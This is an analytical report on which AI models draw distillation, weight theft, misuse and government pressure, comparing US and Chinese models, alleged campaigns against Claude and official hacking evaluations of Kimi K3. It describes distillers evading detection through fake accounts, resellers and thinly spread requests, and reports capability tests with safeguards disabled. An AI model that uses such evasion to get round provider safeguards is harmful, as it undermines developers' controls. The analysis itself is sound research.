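The advisory doesn't give the number of requests each model received, so an entry may represent an afternoon's test or a billion tokens. Small differences in score also mean little, since Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 instead of 161.7 in a separate comparison of open and closed models.

The entry for Fable 5 is doubtful, though it would otherwise be the best evidence that distillers want the strongest model. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert thinks Fable probably had no impact as a teacher for Kimi K3 because it arrived too late. Fable came out on 9 June, was offline from 12 June to the end of the month, and had been back for about two weeks when Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, so Moonshot had roughly 18 days of access.

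### Why query a weak model?

The entries for GPT-3, GPT-4o mini, GPT-oss-20b and Claude Haiku 4.5 look especially odd. The GPT-3 entry may be a mistake. OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before the period the agencies give for Moonshot, so the name may be a label in a log or refer to GPT-3.5.

Price is a likely reason these companies queried the small models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that most distillation uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has, which many models can do. A developer that wants to sort ten million web pages has no reason to pay for the best model. Wildeford also argues that these companies risked little because detection had no real consequences. When the risk is that low, even a slightly useful model is worth querying.

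A weaker model can also be the better teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) studied many teacher–student pairs and found that two large models, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters, often taught worse than one with 32 billion. It found no simple rule for choosing a teacher by size or model family. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. The better teacher already assigned higher probability to the student's reasoning, even when another model was stronger at the task.

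Whether a stronger teacher helps also depends on the stage of training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) shows that in pre-training, weaker teachers can improve stronger students, and strengthening the teacher further can make the student worse. Mistral's Small 3.1 was likewise a better pre-training teacher than its Medium 3, according to *Ministral 3* (2026), although Medium 3 scores almost eight points higher on Epoch AI's index. In post-training, however, the students did benefit from a more capable teacher, Medium 3.1. The alleged campaigns mostly sought post-training material, such as reasoning traces and graded answers, so distillers still have some reason to prefer strong models.

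GPT-oss-20b is the hardest to explain as a teacher of reasoning, because the study of teacher–student pairs found that students from other model families often learned poorly from GPT-oss models. But its weights are public, so a developer can read its full token probabilities, which no closed model's API provides. Or Moonshot may have used it only for comparison.

These entries count against simple versions of both the absolute-capability prediction and the lead prediction. The agencies say Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, which scores almost 12 points higher than GPT-4o. By the time K2 came out, Moonshot could have downloaded DeepSeek-R1, which was far ahead of GPT-4o overall. If the agencies are right, Moonshot wanted a particular skill or style, and a general index can't measure a lead in that.

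Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a field where American models are far ahead, citing a physics benchmark as an example. Interconnects makes the same point about Claude, whose skill at long tasks with tools was hard to find elsewhere in February 2026, while many models were good enough at mathematics. Claude had no such advantage in overall scores at the time, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0, GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 154.6. If a lead attracted MiniMax and Moonshot to Claude, it was therefore a lead in one kind of work.

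### Volumes and rates

The totals Anthropic has published rose sharply during 2026, but they cover periods of different lengths. According to a report carried by Euronext, Alibaba's first campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. Its 28.8 million exchanges over those 45 days average 640,000 a day. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns it disclosed in February, so the table shows what their rates would be under two assumptions.

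| Campaign against Claude | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 150,000 | Unknown | 5,000 if 30 days; 1,700 if 90 |
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 3.4 million | Unknown | 113,000 if 30 days; 38,000 if 90 |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | Unknown | 433,000 if 30 days; 144,000 if 90 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 20 days | 20,000 |
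| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 45 days | 640,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 92 days | 1.64 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 92 days | 250,000 |
| Zhipu, June and July | 3.4 million | 17 days | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek, July | 12.1 million | 14 days | 864,000 |

DeepSeek's rate rose whatever the missing dates are, because its whole February total is less than a fifth of its daily average in July. Moonshot's rate rose if its first campaign lasted more than two weeks. It probably did, since Anthropic describes an earlier and a later phase. MiniMax has no later count to compare.

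Alibaba's two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. If the first rate held for those 36 days and both counts include the same traffic, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges took place during the overlap. The other 128 million would fall in the 56 days from 6 June, at 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate.

Claude didn't improve nearly that much. The best Opus model scored 155.9 when the first campaign began (Opus 4.7) and 157.7 by mid-June (Opus 4.8). If value doubles with every five points, as in the earlier example, the newer model was worth about 28% more. Its lead over the best Chinese model shrank slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.2. If the increase is real, something other than capability must explain most of it. Part of the increase may come from a change in what Anthropic was counting, since the first disclosure attributed traffic to almost 25,000 accounts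 and the second to a main pool of nearly 5,000.

The largest counted campaign also targeted a model that was not the overall leader. GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than any Opus model available during those three months until late July, when Opus 5 came within a fraction of a point of it. But OpenAI has published no comparable totals, so Alibaba may have sent even more requests to GPT. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Distillers who always targeted the leader would have to switch companies several times a year. Querying several models at once is easier, and the agencies' lists suggest that distillers do this.

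### Attention and the American lead

SCSP gives approximate figures for the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which can be set beside the accusations.

| Date | American lead in points | Alleged distillation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 | No public accusation |
| January 2025 | About 3 | First accusations against DeepSeek |
| November 2025 | About 9 | Agencies date campaigns by Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun to about this time |
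| Summer 2026 | About 5 | Largest counts |

From January to November 2025, the lead and the number of alleged campaigns grew together, as the lead prediction requires. The first row doesn't fit, because attention should have been greatest in 2023. But it is a weak counterexample, because few people were looking for distillation then, and a model 26 points behind may be too weak to learn much from the best one. The 26-point figure is also fragile. On Epoch AI's current scores, the lead fell from about 24 points to 14 within that month, as better Chinese models came out.

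The last row is more of a problem for the lead prediction, but the timing is too coarse to draw a firm conclusion. The lead was still almost 11 points at the end of April 2026, and much of the narrowing came with Kimi K3 in mid-July, the month Anthropic's counts end. Anthropic has since reported a fall of 90 to 99% in the amount of data that distillers collect. The lead prediction would imply such a fall, but Anthropic attributes it to new defences.

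Distillation may also narrow the lead that attracts it. If a large lead attracts distillers and they narrow it, a chart would show the heaviest distillation just as the lead was falling, and a reader could wrongly conclude that a large lead doesn't attract distillers. According to another Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, but nobody knows how long the delay would have been without distillation.

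### Popularity and ease of access

People who run AI models on stolen credentials seem to add new models routinely, whether or not the models are famous yet. *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek*, from the cloud security company Sysdig, describes this practice, which can cost the victim hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Sysdig connects the thieves' interest in DeepSeek with its sudden fame in January 2025. But it-daily, citing Sysdig's research, reports that they had added DeepSeek-V3 to a proxy within days of its release in December 2024, and R1 one day after its release, both before DeepSeek became world news.

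There is clearer evidence that ease of access matters. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, well below the best American models of the time, but Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from it. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models and could easily have sued an American competitor. Chinese companies faced little such risk and went after the stronger models, so legal risk seems to have mattered more than the score.

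The pressure also depends on the distiller's circumstances. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that some Chinese companies have come to rely on distillation as a shortcut, that others don't need it, and that losing it would hurt independent companies more than the big technology groups. Alibaba, one of the biggest groups, has the largest total in Anthropic's counts, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because a rich company can send more requests while depending on them less.

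### What else could produce the trend

Several other things changed in 2026, and most would make attention appear to grow faster than it did.

| Confounder | Effect on the apparent growth |
|---|---|
| Better detection | Overstates it, because the same traffic produces a higher count |
| Motives to disclose | Usually overstate it, because companies publish when they want something from government |
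| More users | Overstate it, because misuse grows with all other use |
| New access limits | Overstate it in counts of fake accounts; understate interest in counts of requests |
| Lower prices and scarce chips | Overstate it, because companies send more requests for reasons unrelated to the model |
| Political climate | Overstates it in official acts and distorts their timing |
| Secrecy about successes | Understates it, above all for theft |

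Better detection is the most important of these for distillation. Providers have to decide which heavy users are distillers, and *Caliber* (2026), a paper on defending APIs, notes that distillers' requests overlap with legitimate use in volume and type. A stricter or looser rule would change the count even if the traffic stayed the same. CNAS adds that a developer may see little or nothing of what customers do through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which promises not to share their requests.

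There is a limit to what detection can explain, though. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the shares of traffic that Anthropic detected in two periods, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the true daily rates, then

$$\frac{\text{second count per day}}{\text{first count per day}} = \frac{d_2}{d_1}\times\frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

For DeepSeek, the left-hand side is at least 5.8, even if the February total came from a single day. Anthropic can't detect more than 100% of the traffic, so if DeepSeek's true rate stayed constant, Anthropic must have missed at least 83% of it the first time. If the first campaign lasted 90 days, it must have missed 99.8%. Some real growth therefore seems very likely, although DeepSeek may have had a busy fortnight in July that wasn't typical of the rest of the year.

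Anthropic's motives are easier to document. It used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, and addressed its June accusation against Alibaba to two senators before a hearing on AI. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates that letter to 10 June, the day after Fable came out. Caixin Global (2026) quotes a Chinese intellectual property specialist who thinks American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. If so, their evidence will continue to come out around political events. But Anthropic's IPO, which Osmonbekov (2026) discusses alongside the Alibaba accusation in Fortune, also gives it a reason to keep quiet, since investors may wonder how long a lead can last if competitors can copy it.

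More users would inflate every count of misuse, including hacking and propaganda. Dividing by total traffic would correct for this. If distillation and total use of Claude both doubled, distillers' interest in Claude relative to everyone else's would be unchanged. Anthropic hasn't published the totals needed to do this.

When the price of requests halves, a distiller with a fixed budget can send twice as many. Export controls on chips also encourage distillation. Interconnects points out that a company with more money than chips can use an American API as a substitute for computing power, and that buying disguised access is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A tighter chip supply would therefore increase distillation even if American models stopped improving.

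New limits on access distort the counts. Anthropic found that resellers replace each banned account with a new one, so stricter enforcement can raise the number of fake accounts even if interest doesn't grow. Effective limits also reduce the number of requests, even if interest hasn't fallen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests that the June export order may make American companies wary of showing their most capable models, for fear of more intervention. If they hold those models back, the public record will cover less of what states want most, and no count would capture that change.

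Official acts depend heavily on politics. Axios notes that the White House made its April accusation, in a memorandum, shortly before President Trump was due in Beijing. The September advisory refers to that memorandum and to a presidential one on AI in national security. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a policy complaint had become a technical advisory, a form that such accusations tend to take shortly before governments discuss sanctions. The same campaigns can therefore produce several official acts, so counting the acts would make one burst of distillation look like steady growth.

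Secrecy is the only factor that clearly hides growth in these attacks. Distillers who spread their requests thinly, as Moonshot did, are harder to count, and spies who steal weights may never be detected. If attackers are getting better at hiding, the true trend is steeper than detected cases suggest.

### Verdicts by form of pressure

| Pressure | What attention seems to follow | Confidence | Data that would settle it |
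|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A lead in a useful skill, limited by price and safeguards | Moderate that better models attract more; low on lead against absolute capability | Daily requests by model from several providers, under one fixed detection rule |
| Theft of weights and design secrets | Unknown; theory favours a large lead | Low | Confidential incident reports, counted by an independent body |
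| Hostile use | Ease of access for routine work; capability for demanding hacking | Moderate for routine work; low for hacking | Repeated searches over fixed periods, and evidence from victims about local models |
| Planted text | Audience size and gaps in news coverage | Moderate | Planners' budgets and instructions |
| Demands about opinions | Popularity | Fairly high | A dated list of demands, with user numbers and scores |
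| Demands about military use | Capability and the state's dependence | Moderate, from one major dispute | Similar disputes with other developers |
| Control of access | A dangerous ability that the public can reach | Moderate, from very few cases | The internal reasons for the June 2026 order |

Much hostile use of AI models is routine work. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI describes accounts that used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. Almost any recent model could do this, so a stronger one would hardly attract more of it. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that attackers were fitting AI into their existing methods rather than building new ones around it, and were increasingly using several models. The hacking in Midnight Blizzard's thefts and the AI-run espionage of 2025 needed much more capable models, but there are too few such cases to show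 whether states move to each new release.

Anthropic probably already has the data to test whether distillers respond to a model's lead over its competitors or to its absolute capability. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored only 0.4 points below Opus 4.8, then the best Opus model. On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, which raised the lead to 4.3 points. If distillers follow the lead, their requests to Opus models should have fallen between those dates and recovered afterwards. If they follow absolute capability, their requests should not have fallen, and should have risen only after 24 July. MiniMax showed that a distiller can respond within a day, and prices, politics and detection methods are unlikely to have changed much in eight days. Daily request counts by company and model for the second half of July would be more informative than all the totals published so far.

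## Do the pressures extend beyond the leading American models?

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that are American, closed and near the top of the rankings, so it can't show which of those properties attracts the attention. The leading Chinese models help separate these properties, because many are open-weight and a few have come close to the American frontier.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the bans of 2025

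A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January. Texas and Taiwan barred it from government use within days, and Australia did so on 4 February. Later that month, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea while the privacy regulator investigated.

These bans followed a jump in capability, but the app's popularity explains them better. Officials mostly objected to the app's handling of personal data and its links to China, and they could have made the same objections to a worse model with as many users. Italy had also blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over personal data. By August 2025, Alibaba's best Qwen3 model scored five points above R1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet it provoked no comparable wave of bans.

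Official testing has been more closely tied to capability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has repeatedly evaluated whichever Chinese model was strongest or best known at the time.

| Chinese models tested | Standing at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | The best-known Chinese models | Behind American models on nearly all of 19 benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, released November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
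| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | The most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested | 44% on a private software test, against 78% for GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Ahead of the best open-weight model in hacking | 32% on a hacking test, against an average of 76% for top American models |

The size of the lead depends on the test. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 34 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private result is probably the better guide to the gap.

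CAISI also checks the content of Chinese models' answers. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Training a model to satisfy the Chinese government's content rules therefore makes it more likely to fail the US government's test.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, called relying on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted", according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The department wants American AI to win customers, so it is not a neutral judge of competing models. Customers did not seem to share its view, since downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

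### Kimi K3 and the narrowing lead

Governments responded much faster to Kimi K3 than to DeepSeek's R1. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, the White House accused the company of distilling Claude Fable, and the day after that, the British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. CAISI had taken eight months after R1's release to publish its first evaluation of DeepSeek, though it was probably also better prepared for such work by the time K3 came out.

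The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the frontier. In the main test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same help.

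K3 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. The difference matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give a 90% chance. But one success is a weak basis for estimating $p$, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures.

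K3 is better evidence than R1 that capability attracts official attention, because governments reacted before Moonshot had published the weights. But K3 did not lead other models in hacking, so a lead there cannot explain the alarm. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the model's arrival unsettled policymakers and some in the industry, and that American companies were increasingly choosing cheaper alternatives like it.

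The American lead was shrinking when K3 drew accusations and threats of sanctions. This resembles, in a much milder form, Burdette and Demelash's prediction that a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. A narrowing lead may therefore reduce the incentive to copy the leader while increasing the political pressure on whoever is catching up.

### What Beijing wants from Chinese developers

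DW reports that Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo are common in China's government services and businesses. According to SCSP, most documented cases of government use date from 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the American lead. That timing is consistent with the government adopting the models because they had become more capable, but R1 was also cheap, domestic and free to download.

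The Chinese military was interested in AI before R1 made DeepSeek famous. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the military issued in 2023 and 2024. IAPS says the study found interest in models including DeepSeek's. If those requests named DeepSeek, the military already knew of the company by then. IAPS also cites a Jamestown Foundation report that found DeepSeek's models in military and public security settings by October 2025.

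State use has not simply followed model capability. According to CAISI, Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, but SCSP found only indirect ties between Moonshot and the state. Procurement is slow, however, and officials may prefer an established supplier to the company that currently has the best model.

Since early 2026, Beijing has also required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports that in September officials told some founders and executives that their spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips. This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether every restricted employee's family must comply.

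A wider rule that took effect on 15 September lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they break technology trade rules and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, says Beijing became more worried about losing technology and staff when Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the purchase. Manus was known for an agent that ran largely on other companies' models, so Meta was probably buying a product and a team. So a rival can pay a great deal for an AI company without a frontier model.

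Beijing lets companies give away their weights while it restricts their engineers' travel, which suggests that it values know-how more than any one finished model. Fear of emigration could also explain the travel rules, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford estimate that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That figure covers researchers from all countries, so it doesn't show how many Chinese engineers still want to leave.

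China's internet regulator is also reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed users' requests to Claude. Its concern is much like Italy's about DeepSeek, except that the data would flow in the opposite direction.

### What changes when anyone can download a model

There is little reason to steal a model's weights when its developer is about to publish them. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of releasing the model, so stealing them in the meantime would have given the thief access less than two weeks early. Moonshot's training methods and unreleased models are still worth stealing.

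Disguised access becomes less useful, but some reason for it remains. At four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would require at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes each. Many users will therefore still rent access. Criminals who run models on stolen cloud accounts have used DeepSeek's open-weight models as well as closed ones, because someone else pays for the computing.

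Misuse becomes harder to stop once a model can be downloaded, because the developer has no control over the copies. K3's safeguards didn't prevent the original model from attempting the attacks in the joint assessment.

This matters more as those models improve. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, about five months after Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected organisations. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

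By December, six months after the US government put Mythos 5 under export control, anyone with enough chips could run a model that performed about as well in AISI's tests. Governments could no longer cut off access to that model by giving its developer an order. They can still forbid officials to use it or press domestic companies to drop it, so bans are likely to outlast the other ways of controlling access.

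Bans on the developer's app are poorly suited to downloaded weights. Someone who runs DeepSeek on a computer in Australia doesn't have to send any data to China. That removes the main privacy objection, but the weights still contain the trained censorship and any security flaws. A government worried about those has to test the model itself, and a different company may host each copy.

Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American controls could then lose access to new versions.

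### Distillation without disguise

Open-weight models also show how much developers want to learn from one another when they can do so openly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, it published several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. These were built on Qwen, from another Chinese company, and Llama, from an American one. R1's licence expressly allowed others to distil it too.

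American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service, and Thinking Machines used material from Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. In July 2026, days after Washington threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It named none of them in the passages quoted in AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Where a model's licence permits distillation, the ministry would be describing ordinary use.

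Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese report, based on anonymous sources, about this temptation inside ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. According to the report, ByteDance barred its model team from training on GPT's answers in 2023, then tested its own models for similarity to GPT. Researchers have since asked for an exception in at least three major debates. One followed R1, another began around the end of 2025 as American companies installed large numbers of new Nvidia chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy, and the most intense came after K3.

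In the last debate, researchers suggested distilling only open-weight models, which they could run on ByteDance's servers without fake accounts. The founder, Zhang Yiming, refused, and the company's rules now forbid training on K3. He reportedly would rather fall behind for a while than rely on a competitor's model.

These debates are better evidence for the lead prediction than the request counts. The researchers pressed for distillation when ByteDance seemed to be losing ground, and two of the three debates began after a Chinese rival's success. But they mostly wanted to learn from American models, so a rival's progress can increase the pressure on a third company's model. The episode also shows that Chinese companies don't all behave alike. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accused have overtaken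 ByteDance. Distillation may have helped them, but ByteDance's language models could have lagged for other reasons, and the company was a leader in video generation.

### Mistral and the missing comparison

No country outside the US–China rivalry has produced a frontier model. Such a model would show how much of the pressure depends on nationality. The closest candidates come from the French company Mistral, whose models are well behind the frontier and often open-weight.

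The public record on Mistral is thin. It includes the leak of one model's weights in 2024, but no distillation campaign on the scale of those against Claude. That fits the capability and lead predictions, since a distiller can get stronger answers elsewhere. It also fits the ease-of-access explanation, because Mistral releases so many of its weights openly. The American agencies' advisory covers only American models, so it wouldn't show heavy distillation of Mistral's closed models.

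France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 that gave its services access to Mistral's models. Better American models were available, so national control must have influenced the choice. A home government may therefore prefer a model it can depend on in a crisis to a more capable one, which reverses the usual link between capability and state interest.

### Jet engines and chips

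Spies targeted companies with leading technology long before AI, and not only in the United States. In 2022, an American court sentenced Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal GE Aviation's composite fan technology, which American prosecutors said no other company had been able to duplicate. Xu had cultivated a GE engineer by inviting him to give a talk in China. A separate American indictment accused Chinese intelligence officers and hackers of targeting a French manufacturer and its suppliers between 2010 and 2015. They allegedly wanted the technology behind an airliner engine that the French company was developing with an American partner, while a Chinese state company worked on a comparable engine.

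Cases involving chips are less uniform. Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people in 2025 with stealing secrets of the most advanced process at TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. One of them had left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier, so the alleged beneficiary was outside the US–China rivalry. A close follower can also be a target if its secrets are good enough and easier to get than the leader's. In 2020, the Taiwanese company UMC pleaded guilty to receiving a stolen memory-chip secret belonging to Micron, an American company that ranked behind two South Korean ones. Engineers had taken the secret with them when they moved from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary to UMC.

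These cases offer only rough support for the idea that thieves target technology more advanced than their own. They also come from prosecutions, and the Justice Department deliberately looked for Chinese cases between 2018 and 2022. The comparison is strongest for AI design secrets, which people take with them in much the same way. It is weaker for finished models, which go out of date far faster and whose capabilities can be partly copied through ordinary use.

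#### Copying by customers

A paying customer can begin copying a model immediately, because its answers can go straight into a rival's training data. This makes distillation possible on a scale that has no close equivalent in jet engines. An airline passenger can't copy an engine by flying. The Soviet Union took apart Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines that Britain sold it in the 1940s, but Soviet engineers still had to work out the materials and build a factory.

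#### How long the prize lasts

GE put composite fan blades into airline service in 1995, and the technology was still worth stealing more than 20 years later. A frontier model loses its advantage in months. If an advantage lasts $L$ months, declines steadily and takes $t$ months to steal, the share left for the thief is roughly

$$1-\frac{t}{L}$$

for any theft that takes less than $L$ months. A three-year operation against a 20-year advantage leaves 85% of it. A three-month operation against a six-month advantage leaves half, and one that takes a year leaves nothing. Fast progress therefore makes a slow theft of one model unattractive, but it increases the value of staying inside a developer's network and taking each new version. Stolen weights also work at once, whereas stolen engine drawings don't teach anyone to make the parts.

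### Which pressures are general?

The comparison supports the following division, with the least confidence where only Chinese models are available.

| Pressure | What it depends on | Evidence beyond the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage for know-how | Any valuable lead | Engine and chip cases, and Beijing's travel limits |
| Interest in rivals' outputs | Any useful teacher | DeepSeek's distilled models and ByteDance's debates |
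| Misuse | Any capable model that attackers can reach | Kimi K3's compliance with requests to attack |
| Demands about content and privacy | An audience within a government's reach | China's content tests, and Italian action against both ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
| Theft of finished weights | Closed access | Publication removes the motive |
| Fake accounts for distillation | Closed access and terms that forbid it | Developers can distil open-weight models on their own computers |
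| Sanctions threats and accusations of theft | Mainly US–China rivalry | The exchange over Kimi K3 |

Rivalry between the two governments also affects pressures that would exist without it. If they settled their differences and the limits on chips and access ended, many fake accounts might disappear, but competing companies would still want to learn from the best model, as xAI did from OpenAI's.

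Controls on access presuppose a rival, but it need not be China. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as a precedent for today's AI controls. A French model at the frontier would probably attract spies and attempts to distill it too. Bans and threats of sanctions would depend much more on how Washington and Beijing regarded France.
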